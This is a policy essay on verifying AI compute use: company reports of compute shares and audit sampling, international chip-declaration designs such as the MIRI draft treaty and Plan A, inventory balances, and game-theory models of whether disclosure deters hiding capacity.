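A company could estimate its idle capacity by subtracting the logged chip-hours from the total its chips could have supplied. This is easy, but it counts every job missing from the log as idle time. The auditor learns more if the company also counts idle chips directly, using its lists of spares, repair records and installation dates. If a company with one million H100-equivalents gets 7% by subtraction but its records account for only 5%, the remaining 2% is 20,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform almost 10^25 operations in two weeks. Poor records might explain the gap, but the auditor would know how large it was. Physical measurements could also help, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests one based on the current a chip draws.

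Employees may also notice a false claim of idleness, because chips are scarce. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose by 60% in a year. The article also describes how Noam Shazeer, a leading researcher whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, left for OpenAI shortly after telling one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favor of another project. Researchers competing this hard for chips would want to know why their employer had left 70,000 idle.

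### Publishing the report

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks. It would give the shares, the conversion ratios, and the method the company and its auditor used. It would also list discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, estimate the error rate, and describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects chosen at random. The error estimate is unusual and valuable because reporting 7% idle with an error of one point is a much stronger claim than reporting 7% with an error of five points.

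The report should also state the company's total compute, because shares alone can mislead. In the example, reallocation cuts capabilities work from 66% to 20% of compute. If the company's stock of chips also grew to 3.3 times its former size, it would have as many chips on capabilities work as before. Such growth is quite possible, since Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times what it had been a year earlier. Lifland does say that nearly any kind of pacing would require auditors to verify the inventory as well as the allocation.

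Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures where false statements are punishable. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a dedicated law. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about what Anthropic spent on compute every half hour in early 2026. False financial statements can bring lawsuits from investors as well as penalties from regulators. Dean and Larsen think a reporting requirement would probably lead to a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure the figures were true.

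### What an auditor could catch

Lifland divides the auditor's task into checking that the compute the auditor can see is allocated as the company claims, and checking that the company has no other compute. The first check tests whether the company's declaration is correct, and the second tests whether it is complete. Reading a sample of projects helps only with the first.

Suppose the auditor examines 30 of the projects that the company has labeled as non-capabilities research, and chooses them in proportion to the compute they use. If 10% of that compute actually went to capabilities work, the chance that the sample includes at least one mislabeled project is

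1 − (1 − 0.10)^30 ≈ 96%.

If the mislabeled share is 2%, the chance is only 45%. Choosing in proportion to compute matters because a company could otherwise hide one very large project among hundreds of tiny ones.

These percentages apply to a small part of the company's compute. Non-capabilities research takes 4% of compute in the example, so 10% of it is 0.4% of the total, or 4,000 H100-equivalents. If the company also reported capabilities work using even 4% of its total compute on this line, the line would double in size and half of it would be false. A sample of 30 would then almost certainly include a false entry. The sample therefore checks this line quite well, but it doesn't cover jobs labeled as customer service or chips labeled as idle, where the same amount of mislabeled compute would be less conspicuous.

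The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every mislabeled project they examine. If they recognize only half, the chance of catching at least one drops from 96% to 79% in the first case, and from 45% to 26% in the second. The company's published description is unlikely to be enough, since whoever mislabeled the project can also describe it misleadingly. Auditors need the code, the data and the chance to question the researchers.

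Repeating the exercise helps less than it would if the samples were independent, in which case five samples of 30 would raise the 45% to 95% within ten weeks. Large projects run for months and would turn up in sample after sample, and an auditor who had accepted a project's label in January would probably accept it again in February.

### Error under pressure

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is too weak to verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. A company could have work done on compute that its own log doesn't cover, for instance by another firm, or it could label capabilities work as something else. Executives may lie, or employees may conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

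A company can also defeat the purpose of the rules without breaking them or lying outright. Dean and Larsen consider this a particular danger with outside compute and with the classification of research. They recommend that companies state explicitly in each report that they are not using either to get around the rules. A company that did so anyway would then be making a false statement, for which someone could be held responsible.

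Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure to cheat. Companies have not yet built such a system, so no past audits can support the estimate. It is best treated as a design target until someone tests how often attempts to cheat a working version succeed.

Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the 6% means six percentage points of all compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents could misreport 60,000 of them. An error of that size couldn't hide a failure to cut capabilities work from 66% of compute to 20%. But under a 15% cap, a company could use 21% while reporting 15%, which is two-fifths more than allowed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals, considers requiring 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5%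 for everything else. The possible error would be larger than that 5%. A regulator relying on these disclosures would do better to choose a looser cap that it can verify.

The quality of the audit also depends on access. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have the same access as privileged employees, along with interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, but they may not get the records of every chip. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko raises the concern that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This should affect counting chip-hours less than testing a model's abilities, but an auditor who has to recognize capabilities research needs to know the current research.

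### Secrecy and cost

A company may object that the reports would help its competitors. A sudden rise in capabilities research could reveal a big training run, and descriptions of 30 projects every two weeks would add up to 780 a year. The company could address this by showing the details only to the auditor and publishing the totals. A recent review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, shows that a company can accept this arrangement and what the public loses under it.

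METR's staff had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including figures on training compute by area. Its report appears in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to say where this had affected its findings, and it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

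Compute shares should be easier to publish than most of what METR saw. Anthropic has already had to reveal a rough split of its spending to investors, and a competitor couldn't learn from a figure like "64% capabilities research" which experiments worked. Descriptions of the sampled projects are more sensitive, so a company could reasonably delay publishing them or let the auditor shorten them, as long as the auditor saw the originals.

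The direct costs come from logging, classifying jobs and paying auditors. Companies presumably keep some of these records already, since they bill customers for usage and decide which teams get chips. Classifying millions of jobs and linking each to the agent that started it would be new work.

Much of the debate about the downsides of reporting compute use concerns the limits on research that might follow. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and medical advances. The institute would shift resources away from risky kinds of automated AI research only if that research crossed a threshold set in advance. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, add that any policy should impose little burden or be useful even if the feared risks never materialize, and should not create a regulator that is easy to misuse.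 ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that if American companies' compute or their use of AI in research were limited, the United States would lose part of its lead over China, though probably not all of it.

A disclosure requirement has few of these drawbacks, because a company can report a 64% share for capabilities research and leave it unchanged. Fist and colleagues also recommend giving the government and public more insight into automated AI research. Even IFP's approach would need something like these reports, since a regulator can't tell whether a company has moved its resources without knowing where they were, so the records would have to exist before the company crossed the threshold. This is a good reason to start logging early, but a weaker reason to publish every two weeks from the start.

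### Telling capabilities from safety research

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can clearly separate research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable. A better method for getting a model to follow instructions, for example, does both. The AI Futures Project accepts that a regulator would struggle to separate the two, because the company knows more about its own research and most projects are probably a mixture.

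Dean and Larsen propose counting mixed work as capabilities research. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from work outside that category. This prevents the mislabeling that would help a company most, but under a cap, some valuable safety research would have to compete with ordinary product development for the same chips, and the company would probably cut the safety research first.

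The earlier AI Futures Project proposals avoid the need to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable by requiring publication. A company would have to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety research and publish the code and results. If it used those chips to make its models more capable, it would be paying for work that its competitors could also use. The auditor could check whether the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging the work's purpose.

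But researchers who must publish everything may avoid working on the company's best models for fear of revealing how those models are built, and safety research on outdated models is less useful. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions, as long as any progress on capabilities was still published. It would start with a minimum of perhaps 5% of compute, so that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities work, and raise the minimum toward 25% if the results were good. The group also considers a second approach competitive, in which the company keeps the research private and auditors estimate how much it would gain by using that research in its own models. That estimate would require at least as much judgment as the original distinction.

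## How states could declare their chips to each other

A government can force its own companies to let an auditor check their compute reports, but neither the United States nor China can force the other's companies to open their records. An agreement between them would have to settle what each side declares on joining, who may check it, and how new chips enter the count. Researchers have produced several designs for such an agreement since 2024, but no government has adopted one. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more risks. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

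### What each design would have states declare

The simplest declaration a state could make is where its chips are. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to check this. Inspectors could immediately start visiting each site to count the chips and install cameras. Alternatively, the chips could prove their own location, which would save visits but require security features inside each chip.

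Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider a wider range of agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They find that states could verify some with existing hardware, while others would require special equipment in data centers. They also warn that detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons, would face severe political obstacles. A state would probably refuse to declare the chips in its drones, and could then claim that any chips missing from its data centers had gone into drones.

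Three other designs go into more detail. Baker and colleagues ask how states could check almost any rule on large-scale computing, without proposing a particular limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty to halt progress toward it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains the draft. The third design is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a fictional history in which the two countries make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In their announcement of the scenario, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation and not a prediction.

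| | Baker and colleagues | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states declare | The models, data and code that run on large clusters | Where their AI chips are, and what the chips in monitored sites are doing | Chip factories, buyers and data centers, all of which must register |
| Size at which the rules apply | Thousands of AI chips used for several months | More than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site | Specialized AI chips, but not today's phones and laptops |
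| Who checks | Devices that both sides have vetted, interviewers and intelligence agencies | An international agency with staff on site, alongside US and Chinese intelligence | Each country's own regulator, with other countries able to verify the results |
| New chips | Could have verifiable security features built in | The coalition tracks them from production | Pass from registered factories to registered buyers, who need permission to resell them |

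### Sixteen chips

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would prevent developers from training a model on that scale.

Developers could ignore these limits if they had unmonitored chips, so the draft prohibits concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two ordinary servers. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they would need two and a half years to perform 10^24 operations, which makes banned runs impractical on one such cluster. But they would pass 10^22 operations in nine days, so a legal private cluster could easily carry out a run that needs approval. Enforcing that lower threshold is left to ordinary law enforcement.

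An owner could also scatter chips in lots of 16 and connect them over the internet. Ten thousand chips would make 625 lots. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blogger's defense of Plan A, notes that the largest successful decentralized training run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. But if a leading model takes at least 10^26 operations, a run of that size would still take at least 10^23, ten times the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring.

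The 16-chip limit would also become outdated if researchers kept finding more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one H100 could do the work of 16 of today's H100s after two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. To prevent this, the draft also restricts research on AI algorithms. That restriction may be the draft's most controversial part, but without it the limit would have to keep falling.

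### Moving chips into monitored sites

Inspectors have to find existing chips before they can monitor them. Under the MIRI draft, police and intelligence agencies would combine mandatory reports with sales records, electricity data, tips from employees and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary scheme because some owners would refuse to take part and because each government would assume the other was hiding chips.

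The chips would then have to be in facilities that the agency monitors. A state with 20 million chips could fit them into 200 sites of 100,000 each, and an agency could plausibly keep staff at every site, but not at every university and company with a few servers. This would inconvenience small users, since a laboratory with 24 H100s would have to accept monitoring, move some of its chips or do without them.

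Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors need physical access because remote checks are immature and easy to avoid. For example, an owner could avoid a check that depended on new software in the chip by not installing it. They expect inspectors to begin with continuous access to the chips and to make fewer visits once tamper-resistant controls inside the chips work well enough.

At each site, inspectors would first distinguish inference on existing models from the training of new ones. *Article VII* of the draft provides for continuous verification of all chip use. The agency could use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and controls in the chips. It could also have the operator declare each job. The agency could then rerun some at its own facility to check the declarations.

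### Proving that chips are off

If these methods don't give the agency enough assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, *Article VII* requires the owner to switch them off. Inspectors or technical devices must then continually verify that the chips stay off.

Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it is doing. When an owner shuts down a hall of 10,000 H100s, the reading on its power meter should drop from around 10 megawatts to almost zero. If somebody secretly ran 500 of the chips, those alone would add 350 kilowatts. A meter can't detect whether someone has removed chips from the building, so inspectors would also need cameras, seals and repeated counts.

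Under this rule, the agency could verify a declaration of idle capacity by watching the hardware itself, without relying on the owner's records.

But a state could turn its chips back on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it could abandon the agreement and use them before other countries had time to react. If the parties dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft agreement instead lets states keep their chips so that people can continue to use existing AI models, and it relies on inspectors to notice a violation quickly.

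### Registration and halt switches in Plan A

Plan A would allow AI to keep improving, under a ceiling that the governments raise gradually. Astral Codex Ten describes a chain of registrations for factories, buyers and data centers, all subject to inspection. Data centers would also have to be very secure against cyberattack. Data centers that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove which code they were running.

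According to a short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of chips through audited "whitesites". This figure is secondhand and therefore uncertain, but it gives an idea of the accuracy the plan needs. In a stock of 20 million chips, 300,000 would be untracked. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that states could declare. That makes the target conceivable, but a state could still leave some of those data centers out of its declaration.

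Eventually, either government would be able to halt the chips in the other's data centers at any time. Until the technology was ready, the two governments would use cruder switches or find other ways to make the sites easy to shut down. They might also build new data centers in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's new capacity without attacking its territory. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

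### Undeclared work and undeclared clusters

A state that declares 50 data centers could cheat by running a banned training job in one of them and recording it as customer service, or by building a fifty-first without declaring it.

Baker and colleagues intend their six layers of verification to detect both kinds of cheating.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and states may not trust the chip's supplier |
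| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, while secure computers rerun declared jobs | Needs new sensors and separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
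| Interviews | Investigators look for inconsistent answers | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. If three independent layers each had a 30% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time. But the layers may fail together, because a security service that could frighten employees into silence would weaken both the whistleblower program and the interviews. If those two always failed together, the chance of all three missing the violation would rise to 9%.

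The devices in a declared data center make it harder to divert chips or work to a hidden one, but they can't detect the hidden site. Baker and colleagues suggest supplementing the six layers with satellite images and public information. How small a site these methods can detect is a separate measurement question.

### The inventory balance

Inspectors could also keep a ledger of chips for a single country. Over any period, its entries should satisfy

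opening stock + production + imports − exports − losses − retirements = chips on site.

Losses are chips that fail beyond repair or disappear in an accident, and retirements here are only those chips that the owner has destroyed. An invented country might report these figures for one year:

| Item | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20,000,000 |
| Production | +1,000,000 |
| Imports | +7,000,000 |
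| Exports | −1,000,000 |
| Losses | −100,000 |
| Retirements | −900,000 |
| Expected on site | 26,000,000 |
| Counted by inspectors | 25,800,000 |
| Unexplained | 200,000 |

A 1% error in the opening stock would explain the whole gap of 200,000 chips. If the country started with 19.8 million chips instead of 20 million, none are missing. But 200,000 chips are also enough for twenty clusters of 10,000. If they are H100s, each cluster could perform 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in about a day and a half.

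Errors in the other entries would add to the uncertainty. Suppose typical errors are 200,000 in the opening stock, 70,000 in imports, 90,000 in retirements and 50,000 in losses, while production and exports are exact. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the balance, in thousands of chips, is

√(200² + 70² + 90² + 50²) ≈ 236.

Perfect records of imports, retirements and losses would reduce the error only to 200,000. A perfect first count would reduce it to about 124,000, so most of the early effort should go into that count. Inspectors who wanted to avoid false accusations would have to tolerate gaps well above the typical error.

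The balance should improve after the first year, because inspectors can count the chips at a declared site and use that count as the next opening stock. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so the count can be almost exact, and secretly removing 10,000 chips from the site would then be difficult. A proper count would also separate chip types, because 200,000 missing old chips matter much less than the same number of new ones.

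### The unaudited opening stock

The balance can't reveal chips that a state hid before it joined. If the invented country had 20 million chips but declared 19.8 million, inspectors would expect 25.8 million at the end of the year and find exactly that, so the 200,000 hidden chips would never appear as a discrepancy. Inspectors could discover them only by comparing the opening declaration with independent evidence, such as manufacturers' sales.

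Public evidence is too incomplete for this. Epoch AI has to estimate chip sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the media. Locating the chips after the sale is harder. Epoch AI estimated that its data on individual clusters covered 10–20% of the world's total by computing power in early 2025. The data included less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Governments could do much better by demanding manufacturers' records, and they would have few production lines to examine because TSMC dominates the making of the most advanced chips. But a sales record names only the first buyer, and the chips may have been resold several times since.

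Scher and colleagues argue that states can't ignore old chips and track only new ones, even though the new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Under a halt, the rest of the world stops advancing, so even a small secret project could eventually overtake it. They would rely on police and intelligence agencies to search for the old chips, but the search might still miss hundreds of thousands.

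Plan A can tolerate a larger error because its declared projects continue to advance. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's argument that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with them. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and one branch assumes a covert project with about 500,000, or 0.25%. But if the regime tracked 98.5% of that stock, 3 million would be untracked, six times as many as the covert project is assumed to have. So the argument also assumes that cheats couldn't gather most of the untracked chips into one project. It would weaken during a long pause, because the declared projects would no longer be advancing.

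A workable agreement may need to treat each state's first declaration as provisional. Each state could correct its declaration without penalty for a limited time while the other checked it against sales records and intelligence. This would give companies a chance to admit honest mistakes, but it would do little to persuade a government to declare chips it had hidden.

### Sovereignty

Governments may object to foreign inspectors in their most valuable data centers, and even more to a rival's ability to switch those data centers off. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China control of the agreement through an executive council, of which they are initially the only members. It also protects their right to gather their own evidence, so neither would have to rely entirely on an international agency. Smaller countries would have less reason to be satisfied, since they would be accepting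 inspections under rules controlled by two other countries. Scher and colleagues accept that there is not yet enough political will for the whole plan, and propose introducing it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify the results, without a global regulator. This makes routine inspection less intrusive, but the halt switches would give a rival more power over a country's economy than inspectors have. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any device that can both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement. That would prevent one government from shutting down a rival's data centers on a pretext, but it would also weaken Plan A's deterrent, which depends on each side being able to act alone.

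Critics have also called Plan A's chip rules a step toward a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that they resemble the rules for controlled medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The blog estimates that the rules would raise the chip industry's regulatory burden from average to about the 95th percentile of American industries. It adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration already required chipmakers to identify their customers and to certify the physical security of their customers' customers. This reasonably answers fears about ordinary citizens, who would not need a license for a laptop, but it doesn't address a government's fear of giving a rival control over its chips.

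### Theft of secrets

An inspector who only counts chips learns how many there are and where. Checking what the chips are doing is more sensitive because the evidence may include a company's code, data or model weights. Scher and colleagues concede that verification under their draft could leak secrets, but consider the risk worth taking.

Baker and colleagues propose monitoring devices that would analyze the evidence confidentially. Both sides would vet the devices thoroughly and limit what they can do. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design meant to avoid the need for any chip that both sides trust. Network taps would record evidence and commit the operator to it, so that nobody could alter it later. Separate computers with no outside connection would then evaluate the evidence. Powerful hardware would rerun the jobs, while much simpler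 devices, which both sides could more easily inspect for hidden functions, would compare the results and control which information could leave.

Plan A would reduce the number of secrets by making AI research public. Companies could keep their finished weights private but would have to publish the methods that produced them. A spy in a data center would then have less to steal. Attackers could still use the locations of the sites, but Plan A deliberately makes new data centers vulnerable, so that exposure would not be entirely a defect under the plan.

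### What exists now

States could already exchange lists of data centers, count chips, install cameras, question employees and require chipmakers to hand over sales records. Baker and colleagues think the verification layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. But they expect that cheats will be able to bypass the verification devices in and around chips until researchers make substantial progress.

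Some checks on chips' location and ownership could follow soon. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that governments could introduce in about a year to verify a chip's location, user and purpose. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date for its planned location checks on some foreign cloud companies, and that the checks would be accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would often be enough to show which country a chip is in, but not whether it is inside a monitored building.

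Checking what chips are doing requires more new equipment. Baker and colleagues list network taps, sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures and small trusted clusters among the equipment engineers still have to build or adapt. The software is also unfinished, because nobody has a proven way to detect code designed to deceive a checker that reruns only part of a job. The hardware firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system that uses network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. This is a useful test, but a treaty would have to cover sites with more than 100,000 chips. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* puts the time needed to develop the plan's verification technology at one to two years.

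David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, writes in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that verified shutdown may be the only reliable option until better verification tools exist. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centers to reopen.

The cost of such a shutdown is a strong reason to develop the tools first. At the MIRI draft's price of about $31,000 per H100, a stock of 20 million would be roughly $600 billion of unused hardware. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial verification equipment for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. Even if that estimate is several times too low, the equipment would cost far less than leaving the chips switched off.

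## Does disclosure reduce the incentive to hide capacity? What theory says

Under any declaration scheme, chip owners choose whether to declare all their chips or hide some. Economists and political scientists have modeled similar choices by sellers, lawbreakers and states with weapons programs. Some models predict that disclosure makes hiding less attractive, and others predict the opposite. Which prediction holds for AI depends on which models' assumptions fit data centers.

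### When hiding pays

Suppose hidden chips are worth G to their owner if nobody finds them, and cost the owner L if somebody does. Declaring everything is worth zero. If the chance of detection is p, the average payoff from hiding is

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

The expected gain from hiding is negative when p is greater than G/(G + L). With G = 2 and L = 3, it is negative when p exceeds 0.4.

Disclosure can change p and G, and the table shows how much this matters. The numbers are invented.

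| Situation | p | G | L | p must exceed | Payoff from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 | +0.5 |
| Inspectors become better at finding chips | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| The owner becomes less afraid of a rival | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | −0.2 |
| Detection improves, but a secret reserve is worth more | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 0.67 | +1.5 |

Detection may improve because a declaration gives inspectors claims to check and the right to enter the building. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked on site and could question employees would make it extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved training run unnoticed. This is plausible for a declared data center, but inspectors can't work or question employees at one they don't know about.

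G may fall if the owner keeps secret chips mainly as insurance. A government that suspects its rival of running a hidden project has a reason to run one too, and that reason weakens once it can see what the rival has. But G may rise if everyone else obeys a limit on training, because a hidden cluster once too small to matter could then put its owner ahead. In the table's last row, this effect makes hiding more attractive than before disclosure, even though detection is more likely.

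The prize could be very large. A Lawfare essay that calls the race between the United States and China misguided describes the participants as believing that the winner will "rule the world". If G were 30 and L stayed at 3, p would have to exceed 0.91 to deter hiding. The penalties in current law would do little to deter it when the prize is that large. If a law required companies to declare their chips, with penalties capped at $1 million as in California's SB 53, and a hidden cluster were worth $100 million to its owner, the chance of detection would have to exceed 99%.

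The formula also assumes that an owner who gets caught loses the gain. An AI developer might keep it, because by the time inspectors seize the chips, the developer may have finished training a model and copied its weights elsewhere. The payoff is then G − p × L, and with the same numbers p has to exceed 2/3 to remove the incentive to hide capacity. If G is larger than L, the incentive remains even when detection is certain.

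The speed of detection matters for a similar reason. If inspectors have a 15% chance of finding a hidden site each year, they have a 48% chance of finding it within four years, which would be enough to deter an owner with G = 2 and L = 3. If the same owner needed the site for only one year, the risk would be 15% and the owner would hide it.

False accusations also weaken deterrence, because honest owners can be penalized as well. If inspectors wrongly accuse one honest owner in ten, and each accused owner loses L, p has to exceed 0.46 instead of 0.4 to deter hiding.

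### Silence as bad news

One argument for disclosure is that owners with nothing to hide will want to prove it, which will make everyone else's silence look suspicious. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process "unraveling".

Suppose five companies devote 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of their compute to research that a regulator wants to limit. The regulator knows these five figures but not which company each belongs to. Any company can prove its own figure at no cost. If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes each is at the average of 20%. The companies at 0% and 10% can improve on that by proving their figures. The average for the other three is then 30%, so the company at 20% has a reason to disclose, and then so does the company at 30%. The regulator can infer from the last company's silence that its figure is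 40%.

Unraveling can happen without a legal duty or fine, but only if companies can prove their claims with little burden, and the regulator knows they have the information and assumes the worst of those who withhold it. If disclosing is as bad for a company as 12 extra points of suspicion, the process stops early. The companies at 0% and 10% still disclose, but disclosing would reduce suspicion of the company at 20% by only 10 points, so it stays silent along with the two worst.

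Capacity fits these conditions badly, because the good news a company would have to prove is that it has no chips beyond those it has declared. Showing an inspector 50,000 chips proves that the company has at least that many, but doesn't rule out others elsewhere. Unraveling should therefore work better for disclosing how a company uses a known data center, where the number of chip-hours is limited, than for disclosing how many chips it owns in total.

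For silence to look suspicious, it also has to be unusual among honest owners, and it wasn't unusual in the first round of the EU's energy scheme. A legal duty to disclose can help, because once nearly everyone complies, the few who stay silent stand out.

### Lighter penalties for owning up

A regulator can also encourage violators to report themselves by reducing the penalty for those who do. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analyzed this idea in 1994. Suppose the fine is $100 million and the chance of detection is 30%, so a violator would pay $30 million on average. If the authorities charge $29 million to anyone who confesses, violators will prefer to confess. The incentive to commit the violation hardly changes, and investigators can concentrate on the people who have stayed silent.

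Hidden chips differ from a past violation because they remain useful. In the first row of the table, an owner who keeps hiding them expects to gain 0.5. Coming forward would forfeit that gain, so the owner wouldn't do it even under a complete amnesty. In the second row, where detection has improved, the owner expects to lose 0.5 by continuing to hide them. This owner would accept any penalty below 0.5 for coming forward, but not the full penalty of 3.

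An amnesty is therefore most useful just after inspectors become better at finding chips. But if owners expect another amnesty every few years, they can hide chips now and confess when the risk of being caught rises, so a single deadline would be safer than a permanent offer.

The argument is stronger for companies than for states, because a regulator can write the lighter penalty into law and a court can enforce it. A government that admits to 200,000 undeclared chips has to trust its rival not to use the admission as grounds for ending the agreement.

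### When admitting weakness is dangerous

A company with good news wants the regulator to hear it, but a weak state may not want a stronger one to know that it is weak. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power that already has advanced weapons and a small power that can pay to develop them. The investment may succeed or fail. The small power then decides whether to admit inspectors, who cost little and never make mistakes, and the big power decides whether to attack.

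The small power doesn't know what kind of leader it faces. A dove doesn't want to attack, a hawk attacks whether or not the small power has weapons, and an opportunist attacks only if the small power is unarmed.

Suppose the chance of a dove is 30%, of an opportunist 60% and of a hawk 10%. The small power loses 10 if it is attacked while unarmed and 6 if it is attacked while armed. Developing weapons lowers its payoff by 1 and succeeds half the time.

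If inspections reveal everything, opportunists and hawks attack an unarmed small power, so its average loss is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Only hawks attack an armed one, so its average loss is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The investment has a 50% chance of reducing that loss by 6.4, which makes it worth 3.2, so the small power always invests.

Without inspections, the big power can't tell whether the small power has weapons, so getting them doesn't change the chance of an attack and only reduces the damage by 4. If the big power attacks half the time, the investment is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1, exactly what it costs. The two sides can settle at this point, with the small power investing only some of the time. Some opportunists hold back because the small power might be armed, so it has less need to build weapons.

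In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small power that has weapons may also prefer to stay silent. Revealing them might convince the big power that the small power's leader would share them with terrorists, and so provoke the attack the weapons were meant to prevent. Inspectors can verify weapons but not intentions, which prevents the unraveling that Grossman's model predicts.

The result depends on the cost of the weapons. If they are expensive enough, the small power won't build them even when inspectors can see everything, and the usual view that inspections promote peace is correct. If they are cheap, the small power will probably build them with or without inspections, and at least the opportunistic big-power leaders would rather know whether it has. At intermediate costs, ambiguity can leave every type of big-power leader better off. The small power doesn't always benefit, because an opportunist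 who can't see its weapons may attack by mistake.

Applied to AI, the model predicts that disclosure could lead a weak state to acquire more chips, which is different from hiding more. A state that has to admit it owns only 50,000 advanced chips might buy more. But doubt deters an attack only if the attacker fears what the hidden assets could do. A nuclear weapon can destroy the attacker's army within minutes, whereas a hidden data center would first have to produce something useful in a war. The analogy to nuclear weapons will be weak until states believe that AI running on hidden chips could do serious damage in a conflict, for instance through cyberattacks.

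### Hidden arming and preventive war

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, reach a more favorable conclusion about transparency. In their model, peace prevails when a state can see perfectly whether its rival is investing in arms, because the threat of preventive war deters any investment that would shift the balance of power quickly. When investments can go undetected, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the arms only once it has them. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

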